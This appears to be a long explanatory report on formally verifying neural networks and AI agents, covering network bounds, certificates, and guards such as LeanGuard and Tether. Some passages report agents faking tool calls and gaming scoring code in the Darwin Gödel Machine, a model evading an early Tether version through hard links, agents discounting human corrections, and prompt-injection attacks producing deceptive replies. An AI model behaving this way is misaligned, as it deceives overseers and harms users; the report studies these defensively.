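Rounding also causes difficulty, because verification methods usually assume real numbers, while computers round after each operation. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) can differ in the last digit, so two machines that add in a different order can get slightly different outputs from the same network. In 2026 the competition fixed one version of the software that runs the networks and required counterexamples to meet the specification exactly on it. A counterexample that misses by no more than 0.0001 earns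 no penalty but can't be used to refute another tool's proof. Strictly speaking, the exact definition applies to a network together with the software that runs it.

### Language models, one layer at a time

A verifier that can only run a language model, without looking inside it, has to try every input in the worst case. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that this soon becomes infeasible, because the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten tokens.

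Verification of a model's internal computations has so far covered only parts of small models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives guaranteed bounds on attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier words, in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The bounds apply near five sample texts.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify a tool for interpreting models. Because a model's internal values are hard to understand, researchers train a simpler stand-in network to reproduce them, with units that people can label. In one example, a sentence about cultivating a pathogen activates units related to germs. After a slight rewording, the most active units relate to workplace culture instead. An auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

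Ladner and Althoff prove bounds on how far the stand-in's values can be from the model's when somebody replaces words with synonyms. Including the bounds in training reduced the bound at one layer of GPT-2 by about 90 per cent, but they could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active units that the unit stays in the top 20 after such replacements. This weak result may be due to GPT-2 rather than the stand-in, since GPT-2 changes its predicted next word after 21 per cent of single-synonym replacements.

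These bounds don't yet combine into a guarantee for the whole model. Each layer's check starts from a region around values that the researchers observed at that layer. To join the checks, they would have to prove that every output of one layer falls inside the region for the next. For the layer they report, the region is still about five times too small. As in the two-neuron example, every layer adds some slack to the bounds, and after many layers the bounds are too wide to use.

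### Controllers that stay in a safe region

A controller's output changes its next input, so a bound on one output isn't enough. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes such a system by its starting states, the network that controls it, the equations for how the state changes, the disturbances it must tolerate, the unsafe states, and a number of time steps. A verifier can calculate which states the system can reach after one step, then after two, and so on. But the slack accumulates here too, and the result covers only the steps the verifier has calculated.

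A barrier certificate covers unlimited time. It is a form of invariant for systems that change continuously. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, give three conditions for a function B of the state:

- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
- Wherever B is exactly zero, it is decreasing as the system moves.

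The system cannot get from a starting state to an unsafe one, because it would have to cross from B ≤ 0 to B > 0, and B is falling at the boundary.

For example, let x be the difference in degrees between a room's temperature and its target, and suppose the controller makes x change at a rate of −x. The room starts within 1 degree of the target, and a difference of 2 degrees or more is unsafe. Let B = x² − 2.25. B is at most −1.25 in starting states and at least 1.75 in unsafe states. When B is zero, x is 1.5 or −1.5, and B changes at a rate of 2x × (−x) = −4.5. B therefore cannot rise from negative to positive, so the temperature never becomes unsafe.

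A Lyapunov function also proves that the system returns towards its target. The function is zero at the target, and everywhere else in some region around it, the function is positive and decreases as the system runs. In the example, x² meets these conditions. A Lyapunov function plays much the same role as the shrinking quantity in a liveness proof.

For complicated systems, researchers often train a second network to serve as the certificate. The usual method is to train a candidate on sample states, check it with a verifier, and start again if the verifier finds a violation. Kranzlmüller and colleagues calculate the training loss over whole sets of states instead of samples. When the loss reaches zero, the three conditions hold everywhere, so the certificate needs no separate verification.

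These certificates only work for systems with few state variables. The competition's certificates for nine control tasks have between two and six. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) handles systems with random disturbances and up to five state variables. A certificate has to hold for every state the system might be in, and dividing each of six variables into 20 intervals already gives 64 million boxes. Verifiers can handle images with thousands of inputs because each proof covers only a tiny region.

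### A network that prescribes antibiotics

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) verifies a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. Every 12 hours, the network outputs a dose based on the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The paper proves that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient gets.

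The key condition concerns a single dose. If c is the present concentration, the network must choose a dose for which

**c + (the highest rise the dose can cause) ≤ limit**

This has the same form as the refund rule, refunded + x ≤ paid, and the proof is again by induction, here over doses. If the limit is 40 units and the concentration is 25, a dose that adds at most 12 is allowed, and one that might add 20 isn't. The theorem also requires enough time between doses for the concentration to peak after each one. Otherwise the network might measure 25 while earlier medicine was still entering the blood, just as the two refund requests each read a total of 0.

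Marabou, a neural network verifier, checks the condition on a single dose, which it can handle because the condition is linear in the network's output. Rocq checks the rest of the proof, including the reasoning about the exponential curves that describe how the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The Rocq proof uses Marabou's result as an axiom, so it depends on Marabou being correct.

Unlike the refund theorem, the dosing theorem is about the network itself, with no guard between the network and the patient. It covers an unlimited period, which a network verifier could not do alone. But it applies to a simplified patient whose body is a single well-mixed volume, and the developers trained the network on synthetic data. The competition's drone controller has a similar limitation, because its designers replaced the equations of flight with a small network trained to imitate them. The dosing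 theorem also establishes only a safety property, which a network that never prescribed anything would satisfy.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

The proofs so far treat a network's numbers as given and search for bounds. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether people could shorten a proof by first working out how the network computes its answers. They trained 151 small one-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers were right for 99.92 per cent of inputs on average.

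There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all and record the results. This proves the exact accuracy, but the proof is very long, and the method would quickly become impossible with longer inputs.

To shorten the proof, the researchers studied how the networks work. They found that a network's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in that number, and that the network then copies the number that gets the most attention. A first shortcut uses only the general structure of these networks. If the network is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original input. For the input 3, 17, 50 and 20, it is enough to check inputs made from 50, 20 and 3, and inputs made from 50, 20 and 17. More detailed shortcuts use the explanation of how the networks work, for instance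 by treating all sufficiently small numbers alike.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler inputs | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the detailed explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate one of the network's matrices, with a careful bound on the error | About 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same, with a crude bound on the error | About 2 million | 0.0003% |

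The first shortcut cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Each further saving lowers it by more. The networks are just as accurate in the last row as in the first, but the proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Although small errors in several parts of a network usually cancel, a proof has to allow for the case where they all add up unless somebody can explain why they don't. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists.

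Researchers had to construct these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general method for constructing them and applies part of it to a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The method uses a crosscoder, a network trained to describe a model's internal values at many layers with a single set of features. The method bounds the error at each layer and carries it forward to the next. The resulting bound is informative for a single layer of one type, but over the whole model the errors grow so large that the bound guarantees nothing. The features also describe early layers better than late ones, recovering more than 90 per cent of the first layer's contribution to performance but only 13 per cent of the last layer's.

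Compact proofs have an advantage over robustness proofs because they cover all inputs, not just those near a particular one. But the task had a right answer for every input that could be defined in one line, and nobody has a comparable definition of a good reply to a customer.

### Proofs about training code and training data

Every result so far is about a network that has finished training. A theorem about training could cover networks that don't exist yet. Researchers have proved or tested four kinds of claim.

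The most basic property to prove about training is that the code does what it should. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. To do this, the code has to calculate the gradient, which is how the loss changes with each parameter. A mistake can go unnoticed because the network may still improve, only less than it should. In 2017, Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill wrote Certigrad, a machine-learning system in Lean, and proved that the gradients it samples are correct on average. They trained an image model with it about as well as with TensorFlow, a standard library. The proof assumes that arithmetic has no rounding errors and that the library that multiplies matrices is correct. The theorem holds whatever the loss rewards, so if a shop trained its agent to please customers, Certigrad would correctly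 calculate how to make the agent more willing to promise refunds.

Another kind of proof limits how much altered training data can affect a network. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates a region that contains every set of parameters training could produce if somebody changed, added or removed a limited amount of data. If all the networks in the region give the same answer to a question, tampering within that limit can't have changed the answer. The same bounds can show that a network would hardly differ without one person's data, which is useful for privacy and for requests to delete data.

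This method also uses interval bound propagation, but applies it to the steps of training instead of the layers of a network. Suppose a model has a single parameter w, which starts at 0 and should learn the average of some numbers. The average is 3, and an attacker can shift it by at most 0.5 either way. Each training step moves w halfway towards the average. After one step, w lies between 1.25 and 1.75, and after many steps the bounds approach 2.5 and 3.5. Any property that holds for every w within the final bounds holds for the trained model despite the attack.

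Simple interval arithmetic gives a much worse answer. The update rule is

**new w = w + ½(average − w)**

and w appears in it twice. If the calculation lets the two occurrences vary separately, the range after two steps runs from 1.625 to 2.875, when the true range is 1.875 to 2.625. After ten steps the calculated range is nearly 57 wide, while the true one is about 1 wide. Real training can take thousands of steps with millions of parameters. Sosnin and colleagues obtain tighter bounds with mixed-integer programming, a more expensive method that can keep track of such connections.

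The bounds hold for a known training procedure and a given set of data. They can show that an attacker with access to 20 examples couldn't have changed the agent's answer to a particular message, but not that the original answer was good.

### Evidence of how a network was trained

An outsider may want to check whether a company trained a network the way it says it did. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, 2023) describes a procedure for this, called a proof of training data. The company hands over its data, its code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. The verifier reruns selected stretches of the training and compares each result with the next checkpoint. The verifier can also test whether each checkpoint shows slightly stronger memorisation of the data it was supposedly just trained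 on. In the experiments, these checks caught a wide range of attempts to cheat, including all those known from earlier research.

Despite its name, this method provides statistical evidence. Different hardware can round numbers differently, so repeating a stretch of training may not give exactly the same parameters, and the verifier has to tolerate small differences. A verifier who checks only some stretches can also miss falsified ones. Suppose a training run has 1,000 stretches and the company falsified 50 of them. A verifier who repeats 60 stretches, chosen at random, has a more than 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the false ones. If the company falsified only one stretch, the chance is 6 per cent.

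For a self-modifying agent, such a record could show that a successor came from the training run the gate approved. Approving the run would still require some reason to expect that it leads to good behaviour.

### When self-modification undermines learning

Learning theory offers guarantees about networks that have not been trained yet. Under the standard one, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a learner with enough examples will probably choose a rule whose error rate is close to the lowest of any rule in its family. The examples must be drawn independently from the same source as the future cases, but that source can be anything.

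The number of examples needed depends on the capacity of the family. One measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose a rule sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree 1 can produce every labelling of two points, but not of three. Polynomials of degree 99 can produce every labelling of 100 points, even a random one. An agent that fits a polynomial of degree 99 to 100 past cases can therefore match all of them and still learn nothing about the next case.

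*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that can change the family itself. The agent modifies itself only if it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility, as measured on its limited evidence. Going from degree 5 to degree 6 may well improve the fit to past cases, and so may every later increase. In that case, each step passes the test, but the degree grows without limit. Wang and colleagues call this conflict the utility–learning tension.

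The main theorem is that the PAC guarantee survives self-modification if and only if the combined family of all rules the agent could reach has bounded capacity. Limiting the capacity at each moment isn't enough. An agent that could express only one rule at a time would always have a VC dimension of 0, but if its modifications could lead it to any rule at all, the combined family would have unlimited capacity.

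One proposed gate applies two tests to each modification. The modification must improve performance on separate validation data by a set margin, and it must keep the agent within a family whose capacity is limited in proportion to the amount of data. For example, the gate might allow only polynomials up to degree 10. With high probability, every change the gate accepts lowers the true error rate.

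The theorem shows that a proof requirement can fail to protect an agent if the proof is about the wrong quantity. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The guarantee covers the worst possible source of data, so an agent that loses it may still learn well. Modern networks often have enough capacity to memorise their training data and still do well on new cases. The theorem's assumptions are also hard for an agent to meet, because its actions influence which cases it sees next. If it uses the same validation data to choose among many modifications, that data is no longer independent of the choice.

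Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, add that a certificate for an agent's current policy doesn't cover the learner that will produce its later policies. Suppose an agent learns from both task rewards and people's corrections, and gradually gives the corrections less weight. It could pass every test of its present behaviour while becoming harder to correct. They argue that a gate should also check whether the successor still responds to correction. This is a proposal rather than a theorem, supported so far by a small experiment on synthetic data.

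### The missing theorem about dispositions

None of the work on training proves the kind of theorem the shop might like: "If we train this model on these conversations by this method, the result will never promise a refund that our rules forbid, whatever the customer writes."

PAC learning comes closest because it is about the outcome of training, but it only limits the average error rate over cases like those in the training data. An error rate of one in a thousand would satisfy it, even though a customer who discovered a message that triggers the error could send it every day. A verifier that examines the finished network can rule out every error in a region, but only if somebody describes the region and the error in numbers. To cover "whatever the customer writes", the region would have to include every possible text, and the description of a forbidden promise would have to include "You'll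 have your money by Friday", "I've sorted that out for you", and every other way to give a customer the same impression.

The refund guard protects the money without such a theorem. A promise is harder to control because it is text in a reply, and the shop's database has no number to compare it with.

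## Experiments with agents whose actions are checked against formal rules

The refund theorem assumes nothing about the agent's policy, so it holds even when nobody can prove anything about the network inside the agent. Researchers have now built working agents on this principle. The researchers treat the model's output as arbitrary, as if an attacker had written it, and prove that no forbidden action takes effect. Their experiments measure how much useful work the agent can still do and which harms the rules don't prevent.

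### Proof-carrying code and shields

Computers had to run code from strangers long before language models existed. In 1997 George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, which leaves the hard work of proving a program safe to its supplier. The receiving computer publishes a safety rule, such as "the program touches only its own memory", and the supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys it. The receiver works out from the code what the proof must establish, then checks the proof. If somebody alters the code on the way, the receiver rejects it unless the proof still fits, in which case the altered code is also safe.

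A program that comes with a proof can run freely once the proof has been checked. Nobody can supply such a proof for an agent whose next action comes from a large neural network, so its actions have to be checked one at a time.

In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied formal rules to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They placed a shield between the program and its environment to replace any unsafe action with a safe one. Developers calculate the shield from a specification and a world model, and the calculation must account for later steps. For example, a robot that moves three squares per step and can slow down by only one square per step will cover another 2 + 1 = 3 squares before it stops. If a wall is two squares away, no shield can prevent the crash, so the shield must intervene earlier.

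The refund guard doesn't need to look ahead, because it can always block a request, and blocking keeps refunds within payments. The guards below also depend on blocking being safe. That assumption is usually reasonable for software agents but wouldn't be for a robot moving at full speed.

### A certificate for each action

Koomullil writes the contract for an action as a Lean record that contains the action, its arguments, and the states before and after. The record also contains proofs that the precondition held, that the postcondition holds, and that running the action in the earlier state produces the later one. A certificate for a whole trace is a list of these records with a proof that each action starts in the state where the previous one ended. The 40-dollar refund that the shop's guard blocked can't appear in such a list, because nobody can prove its precondition.

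The guard checks the contract's precondition before the action, but can check the postcondition only afterwards. If the payment provider sends 500 dollars instead of 50, the certificate fails only after the money has been sent.

Koomullil tested the guard on file-management tasks with an agent based on GPT-5. The original plan was to trick the agent with planted instructions, but more than 95 per cent of the time it refused to follow them, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly. The guard blocked 12 of them, while a list of banned text patterns blocked five. Neither blocked any of six legitimate destructive actions.

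The guard missed its target of blocking 95 per cent of unsafe actions because of gaps in the rules, not failures to enforce them. It let through six actions that Koomullil had counted as unsafe but no rule forbade. Five were deletions within the task's limit of five, and the guard blocked the sixth deletion in that sequence. The other action moved a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files had no condition about age.

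### LeanGuard in customer service

Sankar and colleagues tested their guard, LeanGuard, on a larger set of tasks. Its rules can depend on the current state, on whether something happened at the previous relevant event or at least once, and on whether a condition has held ever since some event. This allows rules such as "look up the order before changing it". LeanGuard allows an action only if at least one rule permits it, it meets every requirement that applies, and it matches no prohibition.

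The guard also blocks an action when the data needed to evaluate a rule is missing. Otherwise, missing data could count as permission. For example, if the rule is "pay unless the account is frozen" and the record has no entry for "frozen", a badly written program might treat the account as not frozen and pay.

The experiment used τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and operates a company's software. The researchers turned the parts of its retail, airline and telecom rules that concern tool calls into 45 Lean rules, 583 lines in all. A language model drafted them and people corrected them. Five Qwen models, with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters, attempted 278 tasks once under each of three conditions:

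| | No guard | Guard that only refuses | Guard that also explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that took effect | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls blocked | None | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | None | 34 | 48 |

The zeros follow from the design, since the guard runs only the calls its rules allow. The experiment confirms that the software works as intended, but it is mainly useful for measuring how much the guard reduces task success. Refusals without explanation reduced success by 3.8 percentage points, more than chance would easily explain. Refusals with explanations reduced it by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance.

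That average combines a larger loss in retail, where success fell from 73.9 to 66.0 per cent even with explanations, with slight gains in the other two areas. When the researchers ran one model four times on each of the benchmark's official test tasks, its retail success fell from 86.9 to 75.0 per cent. One retail rule, which blocked 158 calls, is stricter than the benchmark's own and may be part of the cause.

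An explanation names the rule the action broke and gives a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". Agents met the missing requirement and completed the action after 9.1 per cent of refusals with explanations, compared with 5.5 per cent of refusals without them. Four of the five models also completed more tasks when refusals included explanations, though the overall gain of two points could be due to chance.

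When LeanGuard refuses a call, it can search for a similar one that the rules allow. It tries up to 32 small changes to the call and returns the first version that Lean can prove is permitted. The researchers later ran this search on 1,613 recorded refusals, of which 252 were due to the values in the call. It found a permitted version for 88 of these 252, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 cases, the correction was to send a refund to the original payment method.

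No agent received these corrections during the experiment, so nobody knows how much they would have helped. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction on its own. Of those 22 tasks, 16 succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests the corrections were often what the task needed, although agents that find a correction may simply be doing better in general.

### Tether and the effects of a command

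A refund request states its amount, but a programming agent can run any command, and the command's text may not reveal its effects. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a guard from Google DeepMind that runs each command before deciding whether to keep its effects. The guard runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system, records its system calls (requests to the operating system), and uses a proxy to hold back any network traffic. If the rules allow what the command did, the guard keeps the changes and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both. This check happens while the effects can still be undone, unlike Koomullil's postcondition check.

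The guard gives every file a label: Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in increasing order. Suppose a company's inventory is Sensitive, a status report is Public, and only public files may go to an outside website:

1. The agent uploads the report. The guard allows this.
2. The agent copies the inventory over the report. The guard allows this too, and the report is now Sensitive.
3. The agent runs exactly the same upload command as in step 1. The guard blocks it.

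A rule based only on the command would treat steps 1 and 3 alike. The guard also keeps a label for the agent's context, meaning everything the agent has seen so far. When the agent reads a file, the guard sets the context's label to the higher of its current label and the file's.

The policy used in the tests has 24 rules and many exceptions, so it is hard to tell what it guarantees just by reading it. Sistla and colleagues therefore stated seven invariants and used a language model to prove them in Lean for traces of any length.

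| Invariant | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| No secret access | An agent that starts without secret data never gets any |
| No tainted escalation | An agent that has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data can't gain higher privileges |
| System integrity | Protected system files never change, apart from listed exceptions |
| No tainted protected edits | An agent that has seen such data can't change protected files other than caches |
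| No exfiltration | Secret data stays local, and sensitive data reaches only local machines and the application's own services |
| Host blocklist | No data reaches a blocked machine |
| Host allowlist | If the task has a list of allowed machines, the agent contacts only those, local machines and the application's services |

The proof of "no secret access" also uses induction. The context starts with a label of Sensitive or lower. The rules let the agent read only files and network responses labelled Sensitive or lower. After a read, the context takes the higher of its own label and the label of what was read, so it never becomes Secret. No other action raises the context's label. The proof also has to show that secret data can't lose its label before it reaches the context. Copying can't remove the label, because a copy takes the label of the original.

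The researchers replayed recorded runs of programming agents, some of which had a harmful task alongside their real one. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and interrupted 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7 per cent). By comparison, Auto Mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command, caught 91.6 per cent of the harmful runs and interrupted 9.7 per cent of the harmless ones. When the researchers gave Auto Mode Tether's policy, it interrupted only 3.5 per cent of the harmless runs but caught slightly fewer of the harmful ones.

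The comparison favours Tether in two ways. It includes only runs in which Tether can model every action, so it leaves out runs with background processes or databases. The researchers also refined the policy by trying successive versions on the benchmarks' recorded runs, so the perfect score doesn't show how well Tether would handle unfamiliar attacks.

The seven theorems are about labels and abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". They apply to a real computer only if Tether meets the fidelity condition by translating system calls into these actions correctly. The evidence that it does comes from testing. When a language model tried to get past an early version, it succeeded 40 per cent of the time, partly because that version did not account for hard links, which are extra names for the same file. After three rounds of repairs, the model no longer succeeded at any of ten tasks.

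When Tether can't determine exactly what a program did, it assumes the program copied data between files. If a program reads file A and then writes file B, Tether gives B the same label as A. Seventeen of the 74 false alarms came from commands such as a text search of the whole disk, which opens secret files even if the agent never looks at their contents.

### Checking the plan in Lean4Agent

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, use Lean to check an agent's plan, and they do make an assumption about the model. Their agents follow a workflow, a written series of steps with instructions for the model at each one. Every step has a precondition and a postcondition, and the researchers assume that a step whose precondition holds can deliver its postcondition. Lean then checks whether the steps fit together. After a run, further checks look for steps that failed to deliver:

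| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Does some earlier step, or the initial input, supply every variable that a step reads? | Lean |
| Do the promised results of earlier steps satisfy each step's precondition? | Lean, on the assumption that each step can deliver |
| Does an output have the agreed data format? | Lean |
| Does a web address respond? | A Python program |
| Does an output fit a description that exists only in ordinary language? | A language-model judge |

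In one workflow, a step had to verify a software fix using evidence from an earlier step, but it was set up to run without access to the earlier conversation. Lean detected this mistake before the agent ran, but it could not have determined whether the evidence was sound.

Across five models, workflows that passed Lean's checks solved an average of 58.3 per cent of 50 hard programming problems, compared with 43.5 per cent for those that failed. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6 and 27.5 per cent. The experiment used only three passing and three failing workflows for each kind of task. Workflows that pass may also be better written in ways Lean doesn't check, so the experiment doesn't show how much fixing the detected mistakes would help.

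A language model also wrote the conditions for each step. Human reviewers checked 1,460 of these conditions and found 36 errors, mostly conditions that were too weak. Correcting the errors changed none of Lean's verdicts. Another part of the system rewrites a workflow after a failed run. It raised success on the programming problems from 56.9 to 64.4 per cent, although some of that gain may come simply from trying again with the test results available.

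### Models that prove their answers

Necula asked suppliers to attach a proof to their code, and a model could attach one to each answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to do this through an interactive proof, in which a verifier may question the prover before accepting or rejecting a claim. Lecture slides from MIT state two conditions on the verifier: an honest prover can always convince it of a correct answer, and no prover can convince it of a wrong answer with a probability above some small limit δ.

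The experiment used the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. Suppose a model outputs 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159. It can prove this by also outputting the coefficients 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 53 divides both inputs and that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. Any number that divides both inputs must also divide their difference, 53, so no common divisor can be larger. A wrong answer always fails at least one check. The answer 106 fails the first because it doesn't divide 159. The answer 1 passes the first but fails the second, because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

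A small transformer learned this task by imitating conversations that the verifier had accepted. It gave the right answer about 99 per cent of the time, but could prove it for only about 60 per cent of inputs. Reinforcement learning, with the verifier's verdict as the reward, raised the proportion it could prove to 78 per cent. Training on conversations that included intermediate steps of the calculation worked best, at 96 per cent.

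Amit and colleagues point out that the verifier detects incorrect outputs from any model on every input, whereas the model proves its correct answers only most of the time. When the model fails, the user gets an answer without a valid proof and knows not to rely on it. This method covers whatever question the user asks, while robustness proofs for networks cover a region chosen in advance.

However, somebody must write the verifier, which requires an exact definition of a correct answer. Later work tries to relax this requirement. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies verifiers that are themselves trained networks. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses an ordinary language model as the verifier and doesn't claim formal soundness, because such a model can miss a flawed argument or reject a good one on subjects near the limit of its ability. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026)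 considers people as verifiers, and notes that earlier guarantees by the same researchers assumed an idealised person and independent rounds of questioning.

### Finding mistakes in the rules before an agent does

A guard applies its rules to one request at a time, so a mistake in the rules can go unnoticed until a request exposes it. A permission prover searches for such a request in advance. It translates the rules into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. Amazon Web Services has long analysed its customers' access policies this way with a tool called Zelkova, which can determine, for instance, whether a policy lets strangers read a company's stored files.

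NVIDIA's OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, and a supervisor outside the sandbox checks the agent's network requests. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords and keys, and adds them to a request only after the request passes the checks. This helps ensure that consequential requests go through the supervisor, since a request sent by another route would arrive without the password or key. *Policy Prover*, a guide to the tool, explains that people need help with the rules because one setting can make a folder read-only while another makes part of it writable.

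When a rule stops an agent, the agent can propose a change for a person to approve, according to NVIDIA. The prover can help that person by checking whether the proposal stays within a fixed maximum. Suppose the shop's maximum policy M lets the agent read orders (GET requests to addresses that begin with /orders/) and issue refunds (POST requests to /refunds). The agent proposes a policy C that allows any request to those addresses. C stays within M if no request satisfies this formula:

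**C allows the request, and M does not**

The solver finds a request that C allows but M does not, DELETE /orders/1234, which would erase an order. Somebody then limits C to GET requests for orders and POST requests for refunds. The formula now has no solution, so M allows every request that C allows. Testing a few ordinary requests would probably have missed the problem, because they would all have worked.

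Two policies are equivalent if each allows every request the other allows. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) uses this test to check rules that an agent has rewritten. In its example, the original rule allows ports 80 and 443 (numbered network channels) on production systems only. An agent shortens it to "production and port 80, or port 443". Because "and" is evaluated before "or", the new rule allows port 443 everywhere, and a solver can produce a request on port 443 outside production as a counterexample.

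Sistla and colleagues note that OpenShell's prover and the one for Cedar, Amazon's policy language, analyze single actions, so neither could establish that two 50-dollar refunds together exceed an 80-dollar payment. Dogwood, which Amazon introduced in August 2026, adds rules about the history of an agent's calls. But it keeps no permanent labels on files, so it can follow copied data through only a limited number of steps.

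### Harm that the rules allow

LeanGuard requires the customer's confirmation before many actions, but its theorem covers only whether a matching, unused confirmation is on record. In the τ²-bench experiment, a language model, called separately, read the conversation and filled in the confirmation screen. It sometimes made mistakes, such as recording an approval without the customer's payment limit. The guard then allowed, as its rules required, an action the customer had not agreed to. A customer who lies about a damaged parcel can get past the guard in the same way.

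Sankar and colleagues also had a language-model judge look for breaches of the benchmark's full written rules. It flagged 9.7 per cent of conversations without the guard and 6.5 per cent with the guard and explanations. Some of the remaining flags were errors. For example, the judge flagged agents for switching on roaming for customers who were abroad, because it didn't have the data showing where they were. Others exposed real gaps, including that no Lean rule covered agents passing customers to a human colleague too soon.

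An action that the rules rightly allow can also cause harm. An agent with permission to edit a program can add malicious code, and Tether's labels don't change if that code uses no sensitive data. Sistla and colleagues judged that no formal guard could handle 28 per cent of the runs in one benchmark and 22 per cent in the other, because those runs required someone to understand the content.

Replies to users are the hardest case. On DTap, a set of tasks with attacks on agents, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of malicious instructions given directly to the agent from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, and that of instructions hidden in data the agent reads from 22.3 to 3.8 per cent. In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, the guard had allowed no action that changed anything, and in 158 of them it had allowed no action at all. The harm came from the agents' text, which misstated bills, gave manipulated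 diagnoses, ignored patients' allergies, and asked for passport details under false pretences. Among customer-service and travel attacks that needed only a reply, the success rate fell only from 41.0 to 30.2 per cent.

Much of the protection on DTap came from letting the agents read data but not change it. Under this restriction, success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent, and in travel, finance and law it fell to zero. About half of the tasks lost were medical ones in which the guard blocked the agent from registering the patient. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely require changes, the agents still completed about 75 per cent of them, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent.

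## Experiments with agents that modify themselves

LeanGuard and Tether check what an agent does while its code stays the same. If an agent can also rewrite its code, instructions or memory, there has to be a way to decide which rewrites to keep. The original Gödel machine would have kept only those it could prove useful. Since 2025, researchers have built self-modifying agents that use test scores to decide instead, and some have added proofs or error bounds.

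### Agents that keep what tests well

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from one simple programming agent, a Python program built around a language model, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let the agent rewrite this program, including its tools, its instructions to the model and the order in which it works. It can't change the model's parameters or the outer program that selects and scores agents. Each round has four steps:

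1. The outer program picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes one new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its code.
4. The outer program tests the new agent on programming tasks, and archives it if it runs and can still edit code.

The fourth step is a weak filter because it deliberately doesn't require a new agent to score higher than its parent. The best agent's ancestors include two that did worse than their own parents, and a version of the system that always built on the latest agent made less progress.

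The first agent solved 20.0 per cent of a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves tools for editing single lines instead of overwriting whole files, and had begun to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. These changes also helped when the agents ran on other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5 per cent.

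The Polyglot results also show a weakness of choosing agents by test score. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the search, but 30.7 per cent on the whole benchmark. The first agent scored about the same on both, so the 50 tasks weren't easier. A search that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick an agent that was lucky as well as good. The SWE-bench figure comes from tasks used in the search, so it may be too high for the same reason.

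When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a test command and a list of passed tests as plain text, without running anything. Zhang and colleagues reran the system to try to stop this. Their software put special markers in the record of every real tool call, and the scoring code checked the model's own text for those markers, which would show that it was imitating a call. Some agents then cheated by raising the score without solving the problem. They did this more often when they could read the scoring code, so the researchers hid it.

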